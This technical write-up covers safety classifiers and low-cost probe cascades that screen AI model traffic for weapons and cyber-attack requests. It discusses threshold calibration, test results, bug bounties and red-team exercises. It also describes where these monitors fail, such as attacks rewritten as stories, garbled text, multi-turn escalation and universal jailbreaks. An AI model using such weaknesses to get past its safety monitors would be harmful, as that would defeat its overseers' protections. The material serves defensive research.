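If a classifier returns only a verdict, engineers can adjust its prompt instead of a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested nine prompts for its language-model classifiers. Changing the prompt traded false alarms for misses, much as moving a threshold would, but no prompt produced both fewer false alarms and fewer misses than the original.

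A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not prove that a classifier is useful in a high-sensitivity context. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a classifier that labels every exchange safe with complete confidence misses all the harmful ones but has an ECE of 0.001%.

### Three rules based on target rates

Because true probabilities are so hard to get, companies usually choose a threshold by its measured error rates. Three published rules fix different things:

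| | What the rule fixes | What it leaves open | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refusals on a set of ordinary conversations | Recall | Conversations, without labels |
| OpenAI | Recall on a topic | Escalation rate | Traffic labelled by topic |
| Google DeepMind | A weighted sum of errors | Each separate error rate | Attacks, hard negatives and ordinary prompts |

Cunningham and colleagues set their exchange classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. With 10,000 conversations, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. Using the same refusal rate also makes classifiers easy to compare, because the better one misses fewer attacks. But the rate on WildChat is only a rough guide to the rate on live traffic. Two of Anthropic's systems with the same 0.1% target refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production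 traffic.

For its topic filter, OpenAI chose a threshold that catches at least 95% of biology-related content in a sample designed to represent production traffic. High recall suits a first stage because the larger classifier never sees what the filter misses, while a false alarm only adds a second check. However, the filter may not catch 95% of *dangerous* biology content. Recall could be higher on detailed laboratory questions, which are full of technical terms, and lower on disguised ones.

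*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* chooses the threshold $\tau$ that minimises a weighted average of error rates:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\text{error}_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. These weights apply to *rates*, and the groups differ enormously in size, so in the earlier worked example one missed attack still counts as much as about 10,000 ordinary false alarms. If each false alarm cost a user \$50, a missed attack would count as \$500,000 under this rule, or 100 times the figure in the cost formula above. Hard negatives have the lowest weight because the researchers considered it acceptable to flag them occasionally.

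The researchers adjusted these weights after looking at results. They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1. Under the first weights, the type of probe they later selected flagged 0.2% of short ordinary prompts but missed 17% of short attacks. They described the miss rates as extremely high and raised the weight to 5. Under the final weights, the same type of probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and missed 9% of short attacks.

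It makes most sense to cap refusals at the final decision, which users notice, and to set a recall target for the filter. The weighted rule can set both thresholds at once, but it requires a realistic sample of attacks, and the result depends on weights that are hard to justify precisely.

### Joining the stages

Let $s_1$ be the filter's score and $s_2$ the large classifier's. The simplest rule escalates everything above one threshold and blocks an exchange if the large classifier also flags it:

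$$\text{block if } s_1 > t_1 \text{ and } s_2 > t_2$$

Google DeepMind's rule escalates only the exchanges between two thresholds:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & s_1 \le \tau_1 \\ \text{large classifier decides} & \tau_1 < s_1 < \tau_2 \\ \text{block} & s_1 \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

To find the two thresholds, the researchers first send every validation example to the language model. They then let the probe decide more and more of the examples at the two ends of its score range, each time choosing the end that adds the least error per language model call saved. The combined error was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to the language model. Sending more made it worse, because the probe was more reliable than the language model on examples where the probe's score was extreme. The error bars are wide, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

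Anthropic's final system escalates above one threshold but then blends the two logits:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system blocks an exchange when $z$ is above 0. A probe logit of 3 and a classifier logit of −2 give $z$ = 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75, so the system blocks an exchange that the large classifier alone would have allowed. In the experiments that led to this design, Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the same attacks they used to measure the gain, which slightly overstates it. But equal weights did nearly as well, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on careful tuning.

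Blending makes the scale of the scores important. If a retrained classifier ranked exchanges in the same order but produced logits twice as large, its effective weight would double. The classifier logit in the example would become −4, the blend would fall to −0.15, and the system would allow the exchange. Before reusing old weights, engineers therefore need to check the scale of both scores, for example by fitting a temperature to each.

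The thresholds also depend on each other because, as He and colleagues explain, changing the first changes both how many cases reach the next stage and which ones. They try pairs of thresholds, test the error of the whole cascade on a labelled sample, and keep the passing pair that uses the least compute. For Anthropic's earlier two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler method, setting the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. With a filter in front, the cascade can refuse no more than that and will probably refuse less. They could perhaps have caught more attacks by lowering the second threshold until the whole cascade refused 0.1%.

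### How precisely a test measures a rate

Refusal rates this low are hard to measure. If a classifier flags 5 of 10,000 harmless exchanges, the measured rate is 0.05%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.016% to 0.117%. For a service with 10 million exchanges a day, that is a range of about 1,600 to 11,700 wrongful refusals a day.

How accurately a company can estimate the false-positive rate depends mainly on how many harmless exchanges are flagged. Estimating the rate to within about 20% of its true value takes around 100 such flags, which means testing 200,000 harmless exchanges if the rate is 0.05%. Recall is also hard to estimate, because harmful examples are scarce. A classifier that catches 95 of 100 attacks could have a true recall anywhere from 89% to 98%.

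Choosing the threshold on the same sample adds another error. If an engineer picks the threshold that just meets the target on a sample, the true rate will be above the target about half the time. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) found that simple methods of choosing a threshold exceeded the target risk in roughly half of the settings, across six datasets for moderation, safety and search ranking. *Learn Then Test*, which accepts a threshold only if the sample gives strong evidence that the true risk is below the target, exceeded it in 7.8%. For example, to be 95% confident that a false positive rate is under 0.1%, an engineer with 10,000 harmless exchanges needs a threshold that flags no more than four of them, even though the target would allow ten.

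*ConformalGuard* (2026), which tests classifiers on phishing emails, notes that temperature scaling and isotonic regression don't guarantee a limit on the false-positive rate, even when they improve scores on average. It proposes *conformal calibration*, which ranks the scores of known harmless examples and sets the threshold at a chosen rank. If the threshold is the tenth highest score among 10,000 harmless examples, a new harmless exchange has just under a 0.1% chance of scoring above it. This chance is an average over possible samples of examples, so a particular threshold can still be too low. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) covers both guarantees that hold on average and guarantees that hold with high probability.

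Some guarantees are too loose to help at these rates. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a bound for a threshold chosen to flag a share $q$ of $m$ harmless examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true false positive rate is at most

$$q + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the added margin is about 1.4 percentage points, which is 14 times a 0.1% target. Reducing the margin to 0.05 points would take more than 7 million examples. The interval for 5 flags is much narrower because it accounts for how little counts of rare events vary in absolute terms. The same paper notes that controlling false positives does not limit misses.

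### Different thresholds for vetted users

The cost formula justifies treating vetted users differently because a wrongful refusal costs a laboratory more than it costs a casual user, and a vetted user is less likely to intend harm. If a wrongful refusal costs the laboratory \$500 and the laboratory's base rate is a tenth of the public's, the threshold on the true probability rises from 1% to about 9%, and the evidence from the classifier must be 100 times as strong to justify blocking.

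OpenAI's trusted access programme relaxes the rule only for dual-use answers instead of raising every threshold. This is probably safer, because OpenAI lists account takeover among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit, and anyone who took over a vetted account would also benefit from a looser threshold on weaponization.

A company should measure the refusal rate for vetted users on those users' own traffic, because their requests are often hard negatives. Google DeepMind's selected probe flagged 6.7% of short hard negatives but 0.7% of short ordinary prompts. The measurement may also be slow if there are few vetted users. If they send 2,000 exchanges a day and the system refuses 0.05% of them, collecting 100 refusals takes more than three months.

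### After a model update

A carefully chosen threshold can become wrong when the company updates the deployed model, because the new model writes different replies. Liu and colleagues tested guard models on replies from ten chat models to the same collection of jailbreaks. Llama Guard 2's ECE was 5.8% on replies from one chat model and 39.4% on replies from another, though the groups were small. An activation probe needs retraining and a new threshold for each new model anyway. Traffic also changes when a company launches a product or attracts new users, and He and colleagues warn that their guarantee requires fresh calibration for each new population.

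Changes in the escalation rate are easy to detect. At 10 million exchanges a day and a rate of 5%, chance moves the daily count of 500,000 by only about 1,400 either way, so a rise to 5.1% is certainly not due to chance. The cause is harder to determine, since the filter's scores may have shifted or users may be asking more about biology.

Harmful exchanges are so rare that a fall in recall may not show up in these rates. To detect it, engineers need to send saved prompts from known attacks to the new model and classify its fresh replies, because the old replies show only how the classifier handles the previous model. A shadow deployment on the new model can then provide enough ordinary traffic to reset the refusal threshold before the classifier starts blocking anyone.

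## Experiments on fixed test sets

Once the thresholds are set, engineers can run several systems on the same saved prompts and count how many attacks each one misses. Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's first classifiers this way on about 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, which means they stopped about 95% of the attacks that the model would otherwise have answered. This is good evidence that large classifiers add a lot to refusal training, but it isn't evidence about cascades, because the system had no low-compute filter in front of it.

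Four later studies did test cascades. In two of them, the cascade made fewer mistakes than its large classifier did alone. In the other two it made more, and in one of those studies many more.

### A larger model that judged no better

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compared probes with three Gemini models instructed to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. The researchers used four test sets of harmless prompts and five of attacks, which they made different from the data used for training and for choosing thresholds. For example, the ordinary short prompts in the test were all about coding, but none of the ordinary prompts used to choose thresholds were.

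| | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged: short ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Flagged: long ordinary prompts | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Flagged: short hard negatives | 25.5% | 14.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Flagged: multi-turn hard negatives | 14.8% | 19.7% | 13.1% | 11.5% |
| Missed: short attacks | 11.4% | 8.6% | 16.0% | 8.6% |
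| Missed: long attacks | 55.4% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.0% |
| Missed: multi-turn attacks | 27.4% | 13.5% | 20.9% | 26.3% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 10.6% | 8.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 41.8% | 20.7% | 33.9% | 42.5% |
| Weighted test error | 3.71% | 2.04% | 2.21% | 2.64% |

The weighted error in the last row is an average of error rates, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic, so 2.04% is not the share of real prompts that Flash would get wrong.

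Pro is the largest and most expensive of the three models, but its weighted error was slightly higher than Flash's. It raised fewer false alarms than Flash on all four harmless sets and missed more attacks on all five attack sets. A higher threshold for flagging would have the same effect, so Pro may be just as good as Flash at telling attacks from harmless prompts but flag fewer of both.

A standard measure called $d'$ gives a rough check. It estimates how far apart a judge's scores for harmful and harmless cases lie, in standard deviations, regardless of where the judge draws the line:

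$$d' = z(\text{recall}) - z(\text{false positive rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so $z(50\%) = 0$ and $z(84\%) \approx 1$. Comparing short attacks with short hard negatives gives a $d'$ of 2.4 for Flash and 2.5 for Pro. For multi-turn conversations it is 2.0 and 1.9, and for long prompts 4.0 for both. The calculation assumes that both groups' scores follow normal curves of equal width, which nobody has checked. Still, the two models look equally capable. A company that paid for Pro would mostly get a different balance of errors, and it could probably get a similar change by rewording Flash's instructions.

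Size did matter among the smaller models. Flash Lite missed 11% of short attacks but 55% of long ones, while Flash did about equally well on both.

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as these models. It beat Flash on long attacks and known jailbreaks, but did much worse on multi-turn attacks and stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the stories by turning each short attack into a narrative, and another model checked that the rewritten prompt still drew a harmful answer. The rewriting raised the probe's miss rate from 9% to 42% and Flash's from 9% to 21%, so good results on one kind of disguise evidently don't carry over to another.

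Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash and using the probe for the rest gave a lower weighted error than using either alone. A cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. But the error bars overlap at most settings. The researchers also drew the cost curves by trying different thresholds on the test data, which may make the best point look slightly better than it is. They argue that this is harmless because they varied only one parameter.

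Chance also affects the probes' results, because training starts from random values and two runs of the same design can end up with quite different error rates. The researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the run that did best on the validation data. Compared with keeping the median run, this lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average across designs, although the typical gain was only 0.3. For comparison, the gap between Flash and the selected probe is 0.6 points. In simulated repeated comparisons with a probe designed by an automated search, the selected probe did better 51% of the time. There is much stronger evidence that good designs outperform simple ones. The median run of the best design had an error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for a plain linear probe.

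Some of the sets are also small. Every rate for the multi-turn hard negatives is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that there were only about 61 of these conversations. If so, Flash flagged 12 and Pro flagged 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Confident mistakes

Majhi and colleagues found a much larger loss. Their pipeline, GuardChain, runs each prompt through rules, then boosted trees on a CPU, and finally Mamba-130M, a small language model on a GPU. They combined nine public jailbreak datasets, which held 43,523 prompts after deduplication. They tested the pipeline on familiar prompts by splitting the combined data at random, and on unfamiliar prompts by training on four datasets and testing on the other five.

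On familiar prompts, the rules classified 18% of cases and the boosted trees classified 80%, so only 1.9% reached the language model. The pipeline saved a lot of computation, but its F1 was 0.911, compared with 0.968 for the boosted trees alone and 0.960 for the language model alone. Nearly all of the drop in F1 came from letting the rules make final decisions.

The unfamiliar set had 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts:

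| Arrangement | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Rules and boosted trees | 889 | 3 | 0.435 |
| Full pipeline | 1,286 | 7 | 0.573 |
| Language model alone | about 3,116 | about 42 | 0.981 |

The rules and boosted trees together labelled 2,307 attacks, or 72%, as harmless. Adding the language model recovered 397 of these, and it could only recover prompts that the boosted trees had escalated. So at most 1,910 attacks, or 60%, went through without escalation, although Majhi and colleagues describe all 2,307 as confident mistakes that never reached the language model.

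The full pipeline caught 40% of the attacks, a severe loss given that its last stage would have caught 97.5% if it had judged every prompt. The system escalated a prompt only when the boosted trees had low confidence, and they often had high confidence when they were wrong. A classifier's confidence depends on its training data, just as its decisions do, so it is least reliable on the unfamiliar prompts that most need a second check.

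One weakness of the comparison is that 97% of the test prompts were attacks, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.985, higher than any arrangement in the table. The language model flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts, too many for it to run alone on a public product.

The language model may also have had an unfair advantage. Majhi and colleagues used one trained version of it for all their tests, and they describe the last phase of its training data only as jailbreak and obfuscated prompts. If that data included the five held-out collections, the model was already familiar with the supposedly unfamiliar prompts. The effect could be large. Gemma-2B, another language model that they fine-tuned, had an F1 of 0.795 on the unfamiliar set after training on the four permitted collections, and 0.997 after training on a random mix of all nine, which probably included some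 of the test prompts.

The escalation rule was also a poor fit for a high-sensitivity context. The boosted trees allowed any prompt that scored below 0.35, whereas a filter designed for high recall would escalate prompts with much lower scores. Majhi and colleagues tried different escalation ranges on text garbled with lookalike characters and misspellings. When they escalated scores within 0.05 of the midpoint, 4% of prompts went to the language model and F1 was 0.35. When they escalated scores within 0.35 of the midpoint, 34% went and F1 was 0.65. (They report an F1 of about 0.94 for the pipeline on garbled text elsewhere in the paper, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the scores.) Escalating more prompts recovers some of the filter's confident mistakes, but a company might have to send a third of its traffic to the expensive language model and would still miss many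 attacks.

### Paying for accuracy with calls

Minko and colleagues measured this trade-off directly. They paired one of their two compact encoders (147 million parameters) with the moderation model YuFeng-XGuard (8 billion). The encoder classified a case itself when its confidence was above a chosen threshold and passed the rest to YuFeng-XGuard. They tested the pair on PolyGuard, a multilingual set of prompts and replies.

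| Arrangement | Prompts sent to the large model | F1 on prompts | Replies sent to the large model | F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0% | 66.2% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Escalate below 95% confidence | 43% | 77.4% | 35% | 65.0% |
| Escalate below 99% confidence | 62% | 81.1% | 58% | 70.2% |
| Large model alone | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 79.2% |

On prompts, the large model is 19.6 points better than the encoder. Escalating 43% of prompts closes 57% of that gap, and escalating 62% closes 76%. Escalating a random 43% would have closed roughly 43% of the gap, so the encoder's confidence is a useful but not very good guide to which prompts need a second check. On replies, even when the encoder kept only the cases where its confidence was at least 99%, its mistakes on them left F1 nine points below the large model's.

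The saving may also be small. For single requests, Minko and colleagues measured about 0.020 seconds for the encoder and 0.051 seconds for the large model. At those speeds, a cascade saves time only if it escalates fewer than about 61% of prompts. The more accurate of the two cascades escalates slightly more than that, so it would take slightly longer per prompt than running the large model on every prompt. A busy server processes requests in batches, which probably favours the encoder, but Minko and colleagues did not report a comparable batched speed for the large model.

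This cascade is better suited to ordinary moderation than to moderating weapons content. Nearly half of the prompts reached the large model even at the lower setting. A company could get most of the benefit of a cascade only if the filter were more accurate on other languages and on replies, where Minko and colleagues say their encoders are weakest.

### Why probes make good partners

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic report the strongest result for a cascade on a fixed test set. They collected about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set each system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

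One experiment compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two separate classifiers. The small classifier was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the extra-small one was about a third of that size. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, which was less than the extra-small classifier and only slightly more than the small one, although the probe took almost no compute to run.

Averaging the logits of the probe and the small classifier did much better than either alone. Averaging those of the two separate classifiers, which takes more compute, improved only modestly on the small classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the difference to the probe's errors being more independent, citing the lower correlation between scores mentioned earlier.

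This explanation is plausible, since the probe uses the deployed model's activations and the other two use only the text. But the correlation covers all the attacks, most of which every system caught. Two classifiers could rank the easy attacks differently and still miss the same few hard ones. The extra-small classifier was also the least accurate of the three, so it would probably have worked less well in a pair even if its mistakes had been just as independent. Counting the attacks that both members of each pair missed would be a better test.

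Majhi and colleagues counted the mistakes shared by a word-frequency classifier and their small language model. Both got only 23% of the familiar prompts wrong that at least one of them got wrong. Their pipeline gained little from this low overlap because so few prompts reached the language model. Different mistakes help only if the first stage escalates the prompts it gets wrong, or if the system combines both scores.

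Anthropic's cascade averaged the two logits on escalated exchanges. It let through fewer attacks than the small classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the compute.

Nearly all of that computation comes from the small classifier, so a hundredfold reduction means that only about 1% of the classification work went to it. In the later shadow deployment, the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, which corresponds to about an 18-fold reduction. The difference may reflect a more cautious threshold as well as different traffic. Both reductions are large enough that the exact figure hardly affects the case for a cascade.

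### When a cascade beats its large classifier

| Study | Reason for escalating | Share escalated | Cascade compared with its last stage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Probe's score is above a threshold | About 1%, judging by cost | Fewer attacks succeed |
| *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* | Probe's score is between two thresholds | About 8% | Lower weighted error, but overlapping error bars |
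| Minko and colleagues, prompts | Encoder is less than 99% sure | 62% | F1 of 81.1% against 85.8% |
| Majhi and colleagues, familiar prompts | Boosted trees' score is near the midpoint | 1.9% | F1 of 0.911 against 0.960 |
| Majhi and colleagues, unfamiliar prompts | Boosted trees' score is near the midpoint | 20.3% | F1 of 0.573 against 0.981 |

Both cascades that outperformed their last stage begin with a probe nearly as accurate as the model behind it. With a first stage that accurate, a cascade loses little accuracy on the cases the first stage decides alone, and using its score can correct some of the large classifier's mistakes. The encoder was much weaker than the 8-billion-parameter model, so letting it decide cases alone tended to lower accuracy. The boosted trees were accurate on familiar prompts, but their accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar ones.

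McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, add some support for probes as a first stage. They trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, a broader category than attacks. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task, while using roughly a millionth of the compute. The team also tested cascades that pass uncertain cases to a model that uses more compute.

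The two successful cascades escalate different exchanges. Google's escalates the uncertain cases and lets the probe block an exchange when its score is very high. Anthropic's also escalates the exchanges with the highest probe scores, and the large classifier's score can then overrule the probe's. This protects harmless users better when the probe wrongly gives their exchanges a very high score. Neither cascade protects against an attack that gets a very low probe score. The only remedies are to lower the escalation threshold, which takes more compute, or to run a different kind of filter alongside the probe.

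A company can also train a separate model to decide what to escalate. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a *router*, a small classifier that sends hard prompts to a large guard model and easy prompts to a smaller one. In principle, a router could learn to recognise prompts that the small model tends to misclassify with high confidence.

A small experiment by Majhi and colleagues shows how a learned router can fail. They trained one on familiar prompts, using the boosted trees' score and five simple features such as prompt length. On familiar prompts, it reached an F1 of 0.980 while escalating 1.1%, slightly better than a fixed rule. On garbled prompts, it escalated only 0.4%, and its F1 was 0.31, compared with 0.39 for the fixed rule. The router had learned to rely on the boosted trees whenever their score was close to 0 or 1, but such scores were reliable only on familiar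 prompts. Majhi and colleagues suggest adding garbled examples to the router's training data, or escalating more when a prompt has many unknown words. The unknown-word check seems more promising for new attacks, since engineers don't have to guess the attack in advance.

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it receives in use. In these studies, such shifts usually hurt the cheap filter more than a capable large classifier. Rewriting attacks as stories multiplied the probe's miss rate by five and Flash's by less than two and a half. Moving to new collections cut the boosted trees' recall from 96% to 26%. Long prompts were an exception, because the selected probe's design suited them, and it even beat Flash. A cascade's average accuracy on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a new kind of attack, and a company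 should test the filter separately on attacks unlike those in its training data.

### Attackers who can respond

The attacks in a fixed set were finished before the test began, so the set can't show what happens when somebody studies a refusal and tries again. Google's researchers call the test behind their story-based attacks adaptive red teaming. Their original version retried each attack, with feedback on whether each attempt had succeeded, but they dropped it because it did not do significantly better than rewriting each attack once. The results in the table therefore come from single rewrites. Results from the two kinds of test can differ greatly. For example, Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe ranked prompts well on a fixed set but blocked none of the attacks aimed at it.

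Tests built from templates can be even easier. Majhi and colleagues generated 500 conversations that escalated over five turns, from an academic question to a plainly harmful request. The boosted trees flagged every conversation, usually by the second turn. A word-frequency classifier flagged 96%, but in 71% of the conversations it reacted only to the last turn, which repeated a known attack word for word. It would have missed those conversations if they had stopped one turn earlier. Majhi and colleagues acknowledge that the boosted trees' perfect result partly reflects the fixed templates, because the classifier could recognise the wording of the escalation itself.

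Fixed sets also tend to test prompts one at a time. If a system misses 100 of 7,000 attacks, the count doesn't show whether the misses were unrelated or all came from one reusable method. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit, improving the system on a limited set of cases without making it safer in general.

### Base rates and labels

The test sets contain far more attacks than real traffic does. On GuardChain's familiar test prompts, more than half of which were attacks, the boosted trees had a precision of 98%. They also flagged 2.5% of the harmless prompts, so if one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about one flag in 260 would be correct. An F1 score from a balanced test set is therefore almost useless for predicting how a system will behave in a high-sensitivity context.

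Separate error rates for harmful and harmless prompts apply to real traffic better than a weighted error does, as long as the harmless test prompts resemble real ones. Flash, which had the lowest weighted error in Google's test, flagged 0.3% of short ordinary coding prompts. If it could block prompts by itself, a service that receives 10 million such prompts a day would wrongly refuse 30,000 of them, so Flash is not obviously fit for that role.

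Labelling errors matter most when classifiers make few mistakes. If all 7,000 exchanges in Anthropic's test counted as attacks, the probe's 1.4% miss rate would mean about 100 missed exchanges. Mislabelling 1% of the set would affect 70, enough to change which of two good classifiers looks better. Language models graded whether each reply in that test was harmful. Google's researchers suspect that labelling errors explain some of the misses in their own test. In Anthropic's test, an attack also counted as stopped if the classifier flagged the reply at any point, even after harmful text had appeared. Cunningham and colleagues note that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

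Two of the studies report results that seem to conflict. Minko and colleagues report an F1 of 98.5% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 on StrongReject, a public collection of strongly harmful requests. Majhi and colleagues report an F1 of zero for the 1-billion-parameter version on GuardChain's unfamiliar set, which includes StrongReject among its five collections. The gap in the model's categories mentioned earlier can't explain why it would miss every plainly harmful request, and the difference in size seems unlikely to explain a score of zero. The two teams more likely prompted the model or read its verdicts differently. A company should run a classifier on a few dozen obvious cases before choosing it based on a published score.

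A fixed set of prompts also tests only the part of the system that engineers run it on. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was. Finding such bugs requires testing the complete system as users will encounter it.

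## Testing by people who try to break the system

To test a complete system against people who can adapt, companies often run a *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. For Anthropic's first bounty on its classifiers, Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics, professional red-teamers and newcomers. Participants had to get the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues later tested four systems in much the same way, using eight questions.

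### How Anthropic's bounty works

Each participant gets access to the guarded model and looks for one strategy that will make it answer all eight questions in detail. The grading has four steps:

1. A model without safeguards answers each question.
2. A language model turns those answers into a *rubric*, a list of the key pieces of information that a detailed answer contains.
3. Language models check the participant's replies against the rubric and count the items they cover.
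4. A reply succeeds if it scores at least half as much as the unguarded model's answer.

For example, if the unguarded model scored 20 points on a question, the participant's reply would need 10. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a *high-risk vulnerability* if it succeeds on more than five of the eight questions. They use "universal" in their results only for attacks that succeed on all eight.

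The grading compares detail because a jailbreak can get past the classifiers and still produce a poor answer. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one and to 49% under the other. They expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less. The halfway mark is somewhat arbitrary, since a reply could cover half the rubric and still lack the one step that an attacker needs.

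### Thirteen, two, five and one

| System | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade of classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
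| Probe, then large classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The last system has the lowest rate, and Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the most robust of the four, but the counts are very small. The last column gives exact Poisson intervals, the range of true rates consistent with each count if discoveries happen independently at a constant rate. A count of one is consistent with an expected count from 0.025 to 5.6, and dividing those bounds by 198 thousand queries gives the interval in the bottom row.

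All four intervals overlap. The last system received 22% of the queries in the first and last tests combined. If it were only as strong as the first system, it should have had about three of the 14 vulnerabilities found in those two tests, and it would have had one or none about 15% of the time by chance.

The evidence is better for the exchange classifier, which all three later systems use in some form. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries across the three. If these systems were no stronger than the first, a result this favourable would occur about 4.5% of the time. This suggests that judging the prompt and reply together helped, but it doesn't show which of the three systems is best.

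Even these calculations overstate the certainty of the results, because the queries aren't independent. The last test had about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds, so participants probably automated much of the work. A single participant may send thousands of variations on one idea or, if skilled, find several of the vulnerabilities.

The tests also differed in ways unrelated to the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues argue that changing the guarded model from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 mattered little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, which offers some support for this argument. But the report also warns that a more capable model can be easier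 to attack if it can decode disguised text that its monitor can't.

For the two cascades, Anthropic changed the bounty as well:

- It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, for practice.
- It raised the top reward to \$35,000, paid more for universal attacks and paid less for narrower ones.
- It stopped charging queries against a participant's credits.

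Practice questions and larger rewards should help participants find more vulnerabilities. Lower rewards for narrow attacks could reduce reports of attacks that get only six questions answered. Free queries could make a system look stronger than it is. If careless queries double the total without exposing more vulnerabilities, the number found per thousand queries halves even though the defence hasn't changed.

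Discovery times don't show steady improvement either. Participants found four universal attacks on the first system, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates, and one on the exchange classifier after 100 hours. They found none on the two cascades. However, high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours to find, less than those in the exchange classifier before it.

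The only vulnerability found in the last system took 30 hours to find, while the fastest find in each of the other three took less time. Comparing the fastest finds favours systems with few finds, because the fastest of 13 will usually be quicker than a single one. If the time per find were exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 hours in every system, the fastest of 13 would take about 2.3 hours on average.

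### Did the cheap first stage weaken the defence?

The counts are more useful for judging whether the cascades weakened the defence to save computation, and they show no visible loss of protection. The exchange classifier, which judged all traffic, had 0.00885 vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The two-stage system had 0.00878, though it sent only about a tenth of traffic to its large classifier. The system with a probe had a lower rate still. Participants found six high-risk vulnerabilities in 767,000 queries to the two cascades.

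The tests could still have missed a substantial loss. With counts of only two and five, the two-stage system's true rate could be anywhere from a sixth to ten times the exchange classifier's. Anthropic had also built the new large classifier from a newer model, and a better second stage could have hidden a loss at the first. A cleaner experiment would have the same attackers test the same large classifier with and without a filter.

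The bounty also missed some attacks. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had sent the same system 569,000 queries without finding one. Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether those experts also attacked the final system, so the lack of universal jailbreaks found there may partly be due to who tested it.

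### Tests of OpenAI's two-tier system

Before releasing ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked 16 experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety to attack it. They used a pre-release version with early versions of the topic filter and reasoning monitor. Each chose a rubric for a biological risk and tried to score as highly as possible on it.

The red-teamers made 110 submissions that they considered unsafe. They flagged another 69 that they thought were safe but worth reviewing, including 25 needless refusals. Of the 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Before release, OpenAI either fixed each problem or decided after manual review that its policy allowed the content.

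The red-teamers chose which conversations to submit, so 16 out of 179, or about 9%, isn't the system's failure rate. Without the total number of attempts, the result can't be compared with Anthropic's. It does show that people with relevant expertise could get concerning content from an early version, and it gave OpenAI specific problems to fix.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, spent 40 hours over two weeks attacking ChatGPT Agent. It found three partial vulnerabilities, which bypassed some but not all layers of the defence. It concluded that the product appeared more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. OpenAI's account of the test also includes a warning that the safeguards rely heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

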